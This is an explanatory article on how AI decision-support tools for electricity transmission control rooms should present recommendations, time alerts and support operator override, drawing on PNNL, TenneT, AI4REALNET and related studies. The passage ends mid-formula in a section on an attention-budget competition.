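# How AI Decision Support Should Explain Itself to Power Grid Operators, and How Operators Override It

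## What do grid operators decide, and where does AI come in?

An electricity transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to cities and heavy industry. The organisation that runs the grid, called a transmission system operator, monitors and controls it from a control room. The operators who work there keep power flows and voltages within limits, take lines out of service for maintenance, and step in when equipment fails. For decades, their software has mostly calculated the effects of actions they had already thought of. Decision support tools analyse the grid and recommend actions themselves, which operators can accept or reject. A growing number of these tools use AI.

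### Work in the control room

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, has a realistic replica of a control room for experiments. The laboratory's 2022 paper *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes 16 consoles at three desks, facing a wall of 40 monitors. Operators work out the state of the grid from many such displays, which show the system's frequency, local voltages, the direction of power flows, which circuit breakers are open and which power plants are running. Two software systems support these displays. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) as the system for monitoring and controlling equipment in real time, and the energy management system as the platform for stability, forecasting and transmission-level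 operation.

Control centres have already automated much of their routine work. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) lists adjusting generation, reconnecting lines after a brief fault and running regular security checks among the automated tasks. In most centres, operators still switch equipment by hand, study the network before a planned outage, handle emergencies and write the reports afterwards. New equipment has also multiplied the alarms they receive.

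The search for a remedy is mostly manual too. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe this search at RTE, the French transmission system operator where they work. An operator who sees trouble coming thinks of a candidate action, largely from experience, and tests it in a simulator before adopting it. Learning an unfamiliar part of the grid well enough to do this can take months. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, found that power system engineers still had only limited access to automated decision support.

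### Congestion and the N-1 rule

Much of this work concerns congestion, when a line or transformer carries more power than its limit allows or is forecast to do so. The limit depends largely on heat, and therefore on how long the overload lasts. PJM, the transmission system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses several ratings for each line. A line can run at its normal rating indefinitely, but it may be damaged above its emergency rating. At the higher "load dump" rating, it should hold for 15 minutes without tripping. If the actual flow exceeds that rating, operators must cut customers' load to bring it back below the rating within five minutes. In one example from PJM's training slides, at 95°F (35°C), the emergency and load dump ratings are 14% and 31% above the normal rating.

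In Germany, for example, congestion arises because much of the wind power comes from the north and offshore, while the large consumers are in the west and south. The electricity market treats the whole country as a single zone and ignores the limits of the lines inside it, so the transmission system operators have to resolve the resulting overloads. Resolving them cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

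Operators have to look beyond the present flows. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts apiece. Neither has a problem. But if one fails, the other has to take all 120, so the present state already breaks the rule. Westerbeck and colleagues put this as a formula. Let f(e, o) be the flow on line e after outage o, and F(e) the limit of that line. The grid satisfies N-1 when, for every line e,

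max over all outages o of |f(e, o)| ≤ F(e).

Their measure of congestion is the total amount by which lines exceed their limits in this worst case, and their software is designed mainly to reduce it.

Contingency analysis tests the rule through repeated simulation. A program removes one element at a time from a model of the grid and checks for broken limits. The European Union's regulation on system operation requires this at least every 15 minutes and uses the results to classify the grid's state. In the normal state, the grid is within limits and would stay there after any listed loss, given the available remedies. In the alert state, it is within limits, but at least one listed loss would break them even with those remedies. In the emergency state, the grid already exceeds a limit. NERC, the North American reliability body, set a 30-minute interval for a similar "real-time assessment"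 in its standard TOP-001-3. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) makes clear that a person makes this assessment, using information from contingency analysis and the state estimator, a program that reconstructs the grid's condition from measurements.

### Remedial actions

A remedial action is a step that relieves a violated limit. The EU regulation lists ten categories. Some alter the grid and cost little or nothing: bringing a line back early from maintenance, adjusting transformers, switching capacitors or reactors to raise or lower the voltage, or changing the topology (how lines connect inside a substation). Others cost money because somebody has to change a plan. In redispatch, the transmission system operator orders some power plants to produce more and others less. In countertrading, it buys and sells power between market zones to offset the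 flow. The last category on the list is manual load shedding, or cutting off customers' power.

Under the regulation, transmission system operators should also prefer effective and economical actions, take them as close to real time as possible, and weigh the risk that the action itself goes wrong, for example that switching causes a short circuit. Waiting too long, however, can rule out slower actions. An operator can switch a line quickly, but starting a power plant sometimes takes hours, as Marot, Rozier and colleagues point out.

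For this reason, planners resolve much of the congestion ahead of time. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, planners in Germany typically spend about 45 minutes looking for useful switching actions, and those in Belgium try to finish in under 30. Costly redispatch planning begins only after this search. The researchers conclude that an automated tool must deliver its proposals within 15 minutes, or nobody will have time to review them.

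### One decision, worked through

The margins are narrower in real time. The PNNL paper traces one decision about low voltage on the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test model of a grid. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value. Voltage sags where a heavy load has no generator or capacitor nearby to support it, and a deep enough sag can spread until voltage collapses across a whole region.

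The contingency analysis on the operator's screen indicates that losing the line between the LOGAN and SPRIGG substations would pull voltage down to 0.80 per unit. Nothing has failed yet. The operator turns to the operations manual to see how serious the finding is. A value of 0.80 is far below the "load dump low" threshold, so the operator has 15 minutes to act and may go as far as cutting load. The source of the problem is a large load at the HOLSTO substation with no voltage support. From there the operator goes through a chain of questions:

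1. Is the voltage under 0.92 per unit? Yes.
2. Are there capacitors or reactors nearby? No.
3. Are there generators nearby? The closest is at the GLEN L substation.
4. Is it running? No.
5. Is it available? Yes, so the operator requests its start.
6. Is the voltage still under 0.92? Yes.
7. Are there other generators nearby? No.
8. Is load shedding necessary? Yes. The operator starts an emergency load shed at HOLSTO-1.

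The operator completes this chain in a simulator, checks that the plan creates no new violation elsewhere, and only then coordinates with the other parties and carries it out.

Most of these answers can come straight off a display. The last one follows by elimination, yet it is by far the heaviest, because customers lose power to guard against a failure that may never happen. Real procedures hedge that step with conditions. PJM (2026), in the May revision of its manual for transmission operations, sets the following low-voltage rules for 138-kilovolt equipment:

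| Limit | Per unit | Contingency analysis predicts a breach | The breach is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal low | 0.95 | Cost-free actions only; no deadline | Everything except load shedding; 15 minutes |
| Emergency low | 0.92 | Everything except load shedding; 15 minutes | Everything, with load shedding if voltage is decaying; 5 minutes |
| Load dump low | 0.90 | Everything, with load shedding if analysis points to a possible collapse; 5 minutes | The same; immediately |

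When a breach of the lowest limit is predicted (the HOLSTO situation), an operator at PJM has five minutes, compared with 15 in the manual in the PNNL study. A note from PJM adds that any necessary load shedding will follow within 30 minutes. A tool that took ten minutes to calculate would be some help under the 15-minute rule but would miss PJM's five-minute mark.

### Optimisers, learned recommenders and language models

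Software could help at several points in that chain, from tracing the cause to drawing up the whole plan. The kind of software matters to the operator because it determines where an answer comes from and how it can go wrong.

A conventional optimiser starts from the grid as it is now and searches for the best plan by an explicit measure. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so exact mathematical methods become slow on large grids. Westerbeck and colleagues use a genetic search instead. Their program makes random changes to switching plans, keeps the promising ones and repeats, testing tens of thousands of plans a second on a simplified model of power flow. It then checks a selection on the full model and presents the results in under 15 minutes. To save time, the program skips short-circuit and dynamic-stability studies, so operators have to run these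 themselves where they see a need.

Training a learned recommender is slow because developers use a large number of simulated situations, but it then produces recommendations quickly, as long as the grid resembles those situations. PNNL's recommender, ACAT, is of this type. An algorithm compares the current state of the grid with known stable states and works out a sequence of actions to reach one of them. A neural network then checks for violations that the sequence might cause. When PNNL showed ACAT to an experienced user, it had trained the tool for only one test grid with a fixed layout.

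Language-model assistants can answer questions in ordinary prose, look up procedures and run other programs. They write fluently about grids but are not reliable at calculation, so Argonne National Laboratory built its assistant, GridMind, to take every number from tested engineering software.

Few AI tools of any kind had reached a control room by late 2026. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, the congestion tool of the Dutch-German company TenneT, as the first AI-based decision support tool deployed in a transmission system operator's control room. By the division used here, it is closer to an optimiser than to a learned recommender, since it searches for a varied set of good options. Planners at two European transmission system operators are trying out the genetic search program. California ISO, the state's main transmission system operator, uses a language-model tool daily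 to review requests to take equipment out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool reviews more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, but that figure deserves some caution because its author, Khuhro, is an executive at OATI, which sells the tool. The tool checks paperwork before the day begins, which is a very different task from deciding whether to cut load at HOLSTO.

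Machine-learning tools that recommend remedial actions seem to be further behind. PNNL placed ACAT at level three of nine on a technology readiness scale, well short of a working product. In July 2026, the trade magazine POWER reported on a US-funded project, led by Siemens Energy, to rank switching options for operators to review. Its first phase is meant to produce a prototype. Machine learning has advanced furthest in forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, where it informs operators' decisions but doesn't recommend any.

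The companies that run grids aren't asking for more autonomy for AI than this either. When the California tool was at the pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions would remain advisory. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out talk of autonomous operation and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

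### What the operator and the tool have to agree on

Even operators who have the final say need to know what a recommendation is based on and what will happen if they reject it. They may have five minutes to decide, with a screen full of alarms, whether to cut off a town. An interaction protocol is the set of agreed rules for who observes, proposes, explains, approves, acts and records in such moments, in what order and within what time. An explanation is whatever the tool provides, beyond the recommendation itself, to help the operator judge it, such as the predicted voltages, the alternatives, or a warning about checks that the software did not run. An override is any act by which the operator rejects, changes, stops or reverses what the tool proposed or did.

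Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose a tool recommended starting the generator at GLEN L and nothing else. An operator who accepted that as a complete answer would be over-relying on the tool, because the voltage would still fall below 0.92. If the tool instead recommended the load shed and the operator refused, trusting that the line would hold, that would be under-reliance, even if the line did hold. Real cases are seldom so clear, because there is usually more than one way to resolve a violation. The PNNL paper names this as a major obstacle to scoring operators' decisions. Over-reliance can also build up slowly. Marot, Rozier and colleagues worry that persuasive recommendations will erode operators' knowledge of their own grid, which they would need most when the tool fails.

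For the HOLSTO case, a protocol would have to answer at least these questions:

- Roles: may the tool request the start of GLEN L by itself, or only suggest it? Who can order the load shed?
- Timing: when does the tool interrupt the operator, and how long does its recommendation stay valid while the grid keeps changing?
- Content: which evidence appears beside the recommendation, and how much of it can someone take in within the time left?
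- Refusal: how does the operator turn down the load shed or move it to another substation, and what does the tool do next?
- Failure: what happens if the software stops, or turns out to be using old measurements, with four minutes to go?
- Record: what goes into the log, so that an investigator can later establish who proposed cutting off HOLSTO's customers, who agreed, and on what evidence?

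## Who does what, and how does that change with the time available?

In the HOLSTO case, software could detect the low voltage, trace its cause, propose starting the generator at GLEN L, or send the start request itself. A control room can automate one of these jobs without automating the next. How much it should automate depends partly on the time available, because an operator with a day to prepare can work through alternatives with a tool, but one with five minutes needs a plan.

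### Stages and levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for this comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four stages, which look like this in a control room:

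- Acquiring information: collecting measurements from substations.
- Analysing information: running contingency analysis on those measurements.
- Selecting a decision: choosing a remedial action.
- Implementing the action: opening a breaker, or sending an order to a power plant.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the model to farm robots, uses a scale from 1 to 10 for the last two stages. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 4, the machine proposes an alternative, and the person can choose something else. At level 6, the machine gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out. At level 10, the machine decides and acts alone. For GLEN L, level 4 would mean a suggestion on the screen, and level 6 would mean a countdown. If the operator was on the phone and missed the message,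 the generator would start at level 6 but not at level 4.

Control rooms automated much of the first two stages long ago, and decision support tools extend automation to the third. Evidence from other fields suggests that this has drawbacks. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that people's workload fell and their routine performance improved as automation reached higher levels and later stages. But they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect ("the higher the trees, the harder they fall"). A grid company would see the benefits every day but the drawbacks only when the software failed, so it could easily underrate them.

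In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, object that the older models seem to assume a single automated system with a single level. Real operators often work with several systems that barely communicate with one another. Lundberg and Johansson also point out that on the classic scale, machines communicate less as they become more autonomous. An operator can therefore learn from a level what the software may do, but very little about what the two need to tell each other.

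### Three interaction modes

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, includes communication in its definitions. The project's framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, has three interaction modes:

| Mode | Who observes | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Largely the AI, which gathers and combines information for the operator | The operator, sometimes from options the AI has selected | The operator |
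| Joint human-AI decision-making | Both, independently | Both, independently | Both, independently |
| Full AI-based control | The AI, within each task | The AI within each task; the operator decides which tasks to combine | The AI; the operator after a fault |

In the first mode, information flows mainly from the AI to the operator, who does not have to reply. The AI directs the operator's attention to what matters and may offer a set of good options.

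Joint decision-making needs communication in both directions, so that each side knows who is doing what, when and how. Suppose voltage is low, and an operator phones a power plant for help while the software switches in a nearby capacitor. Each measure might be right by itself, but together they could push the voltage too high. The framework also allows a milder version of this mode, in which the AI gives specific advice and the operator accepts, rejects or modifies it. The researchers think this version may be necessary for the two sides to learn from each other.

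In the third mode, the AI runs simple functions, called "autonomous primitives" in the framework, that an operator can easily understand. One might hold the voltage at a substation within a given range. The operator combines these functions to carry out a larger task and ideally never has to look inside them. If something fails, however, control has to fall back to lower levels of automation, where the operator can intervene in the finest detail. To do that, the operator needs to know about the fault, the current state of the equipment and any actions the software left unfinished. The lumberjack effect makes this fallback the weak point of the design, because the most detailed manual work falls to people who have had the least recent practice at it.

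Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the right division of work to vary with the situation and with the abilities of the operator and the AI, so they don't recommend one mode for everything. GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, offers only the first mode.

### Two half-shifts in a control room

TenneT has since studied what a second mode might look like. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) began with observations of operators at work, which Koster's Delft University of Technology thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), describes more fully. Koster sat in a control room for TenneT's regional network for the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, including the handover between crews. Koster spoke with four of the eight operators there: two seniors, who handle most congestion,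 and two regular operators, who mainly coordinate maintenance. Koster used the think-aloud method, in which people describe their reasoning as they work, and kept questions for quiet moments.

During these shifts, the load on one line rose to 110% of its limit. The senior operator waited at first and looked for nearby equipment that could provide relief. The forecast showed no congestion there. When the load reached 120%, alarms went off. The operator came up with two ways to reroute the power and tested each with a contingency study, but neither was good enough. Redispatch would take too long and a forced shutdown was too risky, so the operator isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security.

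With this stopgap in place, the operator arranged redispatch to remove a 50-megawatt surplus. One producer's reduction wasn't enough, so the operator added a second. The cause, discovered only afterwards, was a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts.

The software displayed values and ran the calculations the operator requested, but it didn't propose a remedy or flag the mismatch with the forecast. GridOptions couldn't have helped much either, because it works from the same forecasting software and has no problem to solve if the forecast misses the overload.

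Koster and colleagues concluded from these sessions that time pressure rises as forecast uncertainty falls. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. In real time, they can see an overload but have to act quickly. The researchers present this as a conceptual curve and didn't measure either quantity. The pattern is plausible, but eight hours in one control room can't establish how general it is. Some uncertainty also remains in real time. During the overload, the operator knew exactly how much power the line was carrying but didn't know why until the emergency was under control.

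### Six levels of control

To turn these observations into a design, the researchers used the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson developed to describe how control moves between people and machines. It divides the work into six levels, from handling equipment to working out what kind of situation this is. Koster and colleagues adapted the levels to congestion. The last column applies them to the overload:

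| Level | Meaning in congestion management | In the overload |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | The kind of situation the operator is facing | "This is an overload that the forecast missed" |
| 5. Goals | What the operator wants to achieve | Remove the overload and have a backup plan |
| 4. Values | Performance measures and trade-offs | Immediate relief against the loss of N-1 security |
| 3. Generic | A reusable plan or procedure | Try switching first, then redispatch |
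| 2. Implementation | A specific sequence of actions, with its constraints | The order of switching steps to isolate the section |
| 1. Physical | Equipment, its status and direct actions on it | The reading of 120%; the phone call to have a breaker opened |

Lundberg and Johansson plot each episode on a chart they call a score. Time runs from left to right, and the six levels run from bottom to top. Analysts mark where someone receives information (a perception point), makes a choice (a decision point) or acts (an action point). Koster and colleagues draw one score for the operator and another for the AI, and also mark where the AI presents information or suggests an action.

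A decision and the action that follows from it can be at different levels. An operator might weigh safety against the complexity of a plan, at level 4, and then fix the layout of one substation, at level 1. A score therefore shows whether people still do the high-level thinking or only carry out what the software decides.

### Real time: an unexpected outage

The researchers designed a collaboration pattern for each of three timeframes. The first pattern is for an unplanned outage, where the problem is clear and time is short. The numbers in brackets are the levels.

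1. The software detects the outage and a severe violation of limits (1 to 4).
2. It alerts the operator and indicates the urgency (4).
3. The operator reads the alert and identifies the problem (4).
4. The operator decides that action is needed immediately (4).
5. The operator looks at existing remedial plans, based on N-1 calculations (2).
6. The operator decides on a quick N-2 check with the latest data (2). N-2 means the loss of two elements; since one has already gone, this covers the next loss.
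7. The operator sets the constraints for a new search, for example a result in under five minutes and a focus on one region (1).
8. The software runs the search (1).
9. It shows the results with their trade-offs (1).
10. The operator assesses how well the options work (4).
11. The operator chooses a plan that resolves the congestion under N-2 (4).

Step 7 departs most from one-way assistance because the operator also helps the software, using knowledge of the grid to narrow its search. The software should then finish sooner, but a five-minute search would still use up all of PJM's shortest deadline for a predicted voltage breach.

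The pattern also has no branch for a search that finds nothing useful, although the operator Koster watched was in much the same position when both switching options failed. A complete protocol would need that branch, as well as steps after step 11 for the phone calls and switching that carry out the plan.

### Intraday: staggered plans

The second pattern applies later in the same day, when there is time for the operator and the software to go back and forth. The software forecasts congestion, and the operator prepares a staggered plan, which is a set of actions to take one after another if conditions get worse. The operator notices that one substation layout appears in most of the effective options, fixes that layout, and asks the software to optimise a second substation around it. The software returns results with a recommendation. Some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both layouts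 and requests another round.

Once the operator adopts the plans, the software keeps checking them against new forecasts and raises an alert if the congestion exceeds what the plans can handle. In Koster's version of the design, the steps can range from light adjustments to more invasive switching, so a stronger measure is ready if a milder one stops working.

Koster sees this timeframe as the best for collaboration. Forecasts are accurate enough to plan with, and operators still have a wide choice of actions.

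### Day ahead: diverging forecasts

The third pattern starts with four forecasts for the next day. All of them show congestion, but its severity and location differ with the weather. The operator picks two contrasting forecasts and requests an optimisation for each. The solutions differ, so the operator asks the software to test each set on the other forecast. Some work reasonably well on both. After another round, the operator has a staggered plan that covers both forecasts. The operator then deliberately waits, because acting a day early could mean solving a problem that never appears.

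A day ahead, most of the operator's thinking takes place at the upper levels. The main question is what kind of problem the operator faces, which nobody needs to ask in the real-time pattern.

In all three patterns, the operator makes every decision, while the software detects, presents, suggests, calculates and monitors. This design is more cautious than joint decision-making as Leyli-abadi and colleagues define it, where the operator and the software can both decide and act independently. TenneT's researchers propose two-way communication under full human authority.

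An operator may have no real choice even where the score shows a decision point. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a cockpit system that warns a pilot to pull up before the aircraft hits the ground. The pilot moves the controls but has no real alternative to obeying, so in effect the machine is controlling the pilot. An operator who receives a single workable plan with two minutes left is in a similar position. Koster cites research showing that people often rely more on AI suggestions when time is very short.

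### What the researchers tested

The study's evidence about current work comes from observation, but the patterns are proposals. Koster developed them with control room experts, and TenneT's data scientists and engineers checked that they were realistic. The researchers also mocked up an interface with a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. It lets operators request a search with their own constraints and keep promising strategies in view as forecasts change.

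No operator has tried the mock-up. Koster says staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators, and that testing would have been premature because much of the system didn't exist yet. Instead, Koster showed storyboards to a TenneT researcher who specialises in control rooms and to the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, in separate one-hour online sessions. Both liked being able to follow a plan's effectiveness over time, and the researcher called the result feasible. Neither session could show whether an operator would set good constraints under pressure, or whether doing so would lead to better or faster decisions.

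The wider AI4REALNET project has prepared ways to test this. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's account of the project up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. It also describes early work on adjustable autonomy and on a human "director" who supervises several AI agents. Some of the project's software continues in AINETUS, an open-source project hosted by LF Energy, which lists it at the "Sandbox" stage.

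### Should the tool stay in assistance mode?

Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to stay in assistance mode until it has proved sufficiently reliable, robust and explainable. Operators had full control before the tool arrived, and the researchers argue that introducing it gradually gives operators time to learn how it behaves and to develop trust in it. The lumberjack effect supports this caution. The researchers also write that the tool still lacks measures of its own uncertainty, robustness and reliability. Until someone develops those measures and sets the thresholds the tool must meet, nobody can say when it is ready for a more advanced mode.

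The argument against waiting is that one-way assistance makes no use of what operators know. Koster saw them combine maintenance schedules, market prices and weather radar to judge whether a predicted overload would happen. They formed and tested theories about the grid but couldn't enter them into the optimiser. An operator who knows that a plant is producing 70 undeclared megawatts should be able to tell the software and ask for a new plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues themselves accept part of this argument, and suggest letting operators enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the tool's.

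Treating communication and authority separately makes the two positions easier to reconcile. An operator who constrains a search stays involved in the problem and gives the software no new power to act. The lumberjack effect is a reason to be careful about giving software more authority, but it is little reason to stop operators from giving the software input. TenneT could therefore open the second channel, from operator to software, well before it considers letting the AI act.

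Letting operators steer the optimiser also has drawbacks. The lead engineer who reviewed Koster's design doubted that operators need so much control, and thought that a properly constrained optimiser should ideally do the job by itself. The engineer also noted that the new interface demands active interaction, whereas earlier designs tended to guide users through a workflow. That is a serious drawback in an emergency. Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watch only the bar charts of line loading, and that extra information gets in their way. A badly chosen constraint could also exclude the best solution. These objections are weakest for intraday planning, where operators have time to notice a poor constraint and run the search again, so it seems sensible to start there.

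If a grid company later allowed AI to act, requiring the operator's consent for each action would be a natural first step. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of teams of people and software agents, cites earlier research in which performance improved most when the agent asked for consent before acting. Working manually did nothing to reduce operators' workload, and full autonomy left them too little involved. That research didn't involve power grids, so it offers only tentative support for starting this way.

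### Who switches modes, and how does everyone know?

A control room with more than one interaction mode needs someone or something to switch between them. The AI4REALNET framework lists mode selection as one of its eight core functions but leaves open who makes the final decision.

The software could switch between levels of automation automatically. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator with two levels. At the high level, the system resolves short-term conflicts between aircraft itself. If the controller's vigilance drops, the system switches to the low level, where it highlights the aircraft and the controller has to resolve the conflict. The switch is meant to re-engage a controller who has become a passive observer. In a grid control room, the same rule could leave the operator with extra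 work just as an emergency begins.

Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose a gentler handover. The person and the automation already work in parallel, for instance with one handling goals and the other plans. When the automation can no longer handle the situation alone, it consults the person instead of forcing a sudden takeover. This depends on the software detecting its limits in time, which it may fail to do if its forecast is wrong.

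Operators could also control the switch. That keeps authority clear, but it adds a task when they are busiest, and they might hand over more than they intended or forget to take it back. A third option is to tie the AI's authority to the state of the grid. Koster describes how TenneT already does this for people. In the alert state, operators ask power producers to reduce output and can compensate them for it. In an emergency, they can order the reduction without consent. Everyone in the room works from the same defined state, so they know which powers apply. A company could add the AI's permissions to those definitions, and might well decide to reduce them in an emergency while expanding the operator's.

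Whichever method a company chooses, operators have to be able to see which mode the system is in. Koster's design principles call for a shared display of what the operator and the system are each doing, including which searches are running. But an operator can see that a search is running without knowing whether the software may act on the result. Koster also describes the shift from one timeframe to the next as gradual. That is fine while the operator makes every decision, but the software's permission to open a breaker needs an exact start and end.

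Shift changes make this harder. An operator may adopt a staggered plan in the afternoon and set the software to monitor it, but a later alert may reach someone on the evening crew. That person needs to know who approved the plan, what the software is allowed to do next, and whether it needs a response.

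## When should the system call for the operator's attention?

Alerts usually interrupt operators who are busy with something else, and operators who are interrupted too often stop giving the alerts much thought. But if the tool alerts them only once it can no longer handle a problem, they have to take over without having followed it. Lowering one of these risks tends to raise the other, so the protocol needs a rule for when the tool may interrupt.

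### Too many alarms, or too few

New equipment has already multiplied the alarms in control rooms so much that Marot, Kelly and colleagues describe operators as "swamped by superfluous information".

Refineries and chemical plants have alarm-management standards, chiefly ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response. Under its guidance, an average of one alarm per ten minutes is very likely acceptable, two is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten is an alarm flood. SmartSights, which sells software for measuring plants against both standards, warns in its manual that messages other than alarms distract operators. By that reasoning, news of a slightly cheaper switching plan belongs on a display the operator can check when there is time.

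The second problem is the "out-of-the-loop" effect, which *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) attributes to "too much reliability". Operators who supervise a system that nearly always works disengage from it, and when they have to step in, they don't know what the problem is or where. Asking them to stay constantly vigilant won't solve this, because people may be physiologically incapable of it.

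The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how much operators can depend on alarms to call their attention. At 14:14, the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and nobody in the control room noticed. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped. The operators received no alarms and believed the grid was healthy, even though other companies phoned to report signs of trouble. The cascading failure that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force listed FirstEnergy's inadequate awareness of its own system among the causes.

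No AI was involved, but a tool that alerts operators only when their help is needed would make them depend on silence in the same way. They need a way to tell whether nothing is wrong or the software has stopped, such as a display of when the tool last completed a check and how old its measurements were.

### Pushed and requested explanations

A tool can show an explanation automatically or wait until the operator asks for it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly distinguish "animation", in which alerts and questions prompt the operator to think, from "exploration", in which operators investigate for themselves. Marot, Donnot and colleagues apply the idea to confidence. In their passive approach, the tool shows a confidence level beside every recommendation and leaves the operator to act on it. In the active approach, it sends a warning when confidence is low, which reaches even an operator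 who is looking elsewhere.

Explanations shown only on request take up no attention until an operator wants them. But operators who trust a wrong recommendation have little reason to ask, so they don't see the evidence that might change their minds. Explanations shown automatically avoid this problem but take time to read, which is a serious drawback under a five-minute deadline.

Marot, Rozier and colleagues want an assistant to interrupt less often when the operator is under more pressure, with messages that are shorter and quicker to dismiss. If the assistant is unsure, it should give the probable reason, such as missing data or a poor forecast. For the low-voltage case at HOLSTO, the tool could send a one-sentence alert naming the power line whose loss would cause the problem, the predicted voltage and the time left to act. It could show the calculations only if the operator asks for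 them.

### What should trigger an alert?

Several events could justify an interruption:

- Low confidence: the tool doubts that its own action or recommendation will work.
- An unfamiliar recommendation: Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions alert operators when it recommends a remedial action not seen before. The action may still be a good one, and operators could learn from it.
- A changed forecast: new wind or demand figures alter the expected congestion. Forecasts change all day, so the alert should depend on whether the change affects a decision.
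- A plan that stops working: a staggered plan can no longer handle the latest forecast. This has the strongest claim on attention, because the operator is relying on the plan.
- Missing data: Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes work on alerting the operator when data limitations prevent an assistant from acting with full autonomy.

These triggers don't determine how soon the operator needs to know. Marot, Rozier and colleagues give an example that starts at 7:00, when forecasts show two possible incidents. One could overload lines in area 1 at about 9:00, and three corrective actions are available. The other could hit area 2 at about 8:30, but only one preventive action would help, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to start it. Area 2 therefore justifies an immediate interruption, even though the forecast may be wrong. Area 1 can wait. In one version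 of the example, a simulation at 8:00 shows that its problem has disappeared, so an alarm about it at 7:00 would have wasted the operator's time.

The deadline for the slowest useful action is a better guide to timing an alert than the severity of the overload alone. The reliability of the forecast also matters. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) forecasts transformer overloads on local, low-voltage grids and estimates how significant each one is and how well the alarm holds up if the forecast is off. A tool with both estimates could delay an alarm that a small forecast error would cancel, as long as there was still time to act later.

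### Hypervision: tasks instead of alarms

Better triggers reduce interruptions, but the operator still has to work out which messages belong together. Suppose a line trips, two neighbouring lines overload and the voltage falls at a substation. Conventional supervision may present four alarms in different programs. Hypervision, which Marot, Rozier and colleagues propose, would combine them on one screen into a single task, such as "relieve the overload in area 2 by 8:30".

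Each task shows the problem, its priority, the time left, related events, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. It also records the decision afterwards. Operators can pause a task, return to it or pass it to a colleague. Ideally, most tasks come from forecasts, so operators can prepare before any limit is exceeded.

This arrangement depends on the software grouping and ranking events correctly. If the software files an unusual alarm under the wrong task, the operator may never see it. Marot, Rozier and colleagues therefore want operators to be able to create, edit and reorder tasks. The operator who suspected an undeclared power plant could then open a task that no forecast had prompted.

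CORDIS reports that the AI4REALNET project has built a hypervision tool that combines AI recommendations with views of their context. GridOptions was still a standalone program with a simple interface when Leyli-abadi and colleagues described it in 2025. Adding several such programs to a control room would recreate the clutter that hypervision is meant to remove.

### Attention as a budget

Marot, Donnot and colleagues quantified how often is too often to call for the operator's attention for their 2021 competition, "Learning to run a power network with trust", which attracted 100 participants. Entrants submitted agents, programs that run a simulated grid by themselves. Each agent also had to warn a human operator when it predicted that it would fail.

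The grid was a third of the IEEE 118-bus network, divided into three alarm areas. Agents operated it for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. They could switch equipment at substations, which was cheap, or change power plants' output, which was expensive. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, which could start a cascade. The week ended in failure as soon as any demand went unmet.

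The operator existed only as an attention budget. An alarm cost 1 point. Without alarms, the budget recovered at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. If b(t) is the budget at step t, and a day has 288 steps, then:

b(t + 1) = b(t) − 1 if the agent raises an alarm

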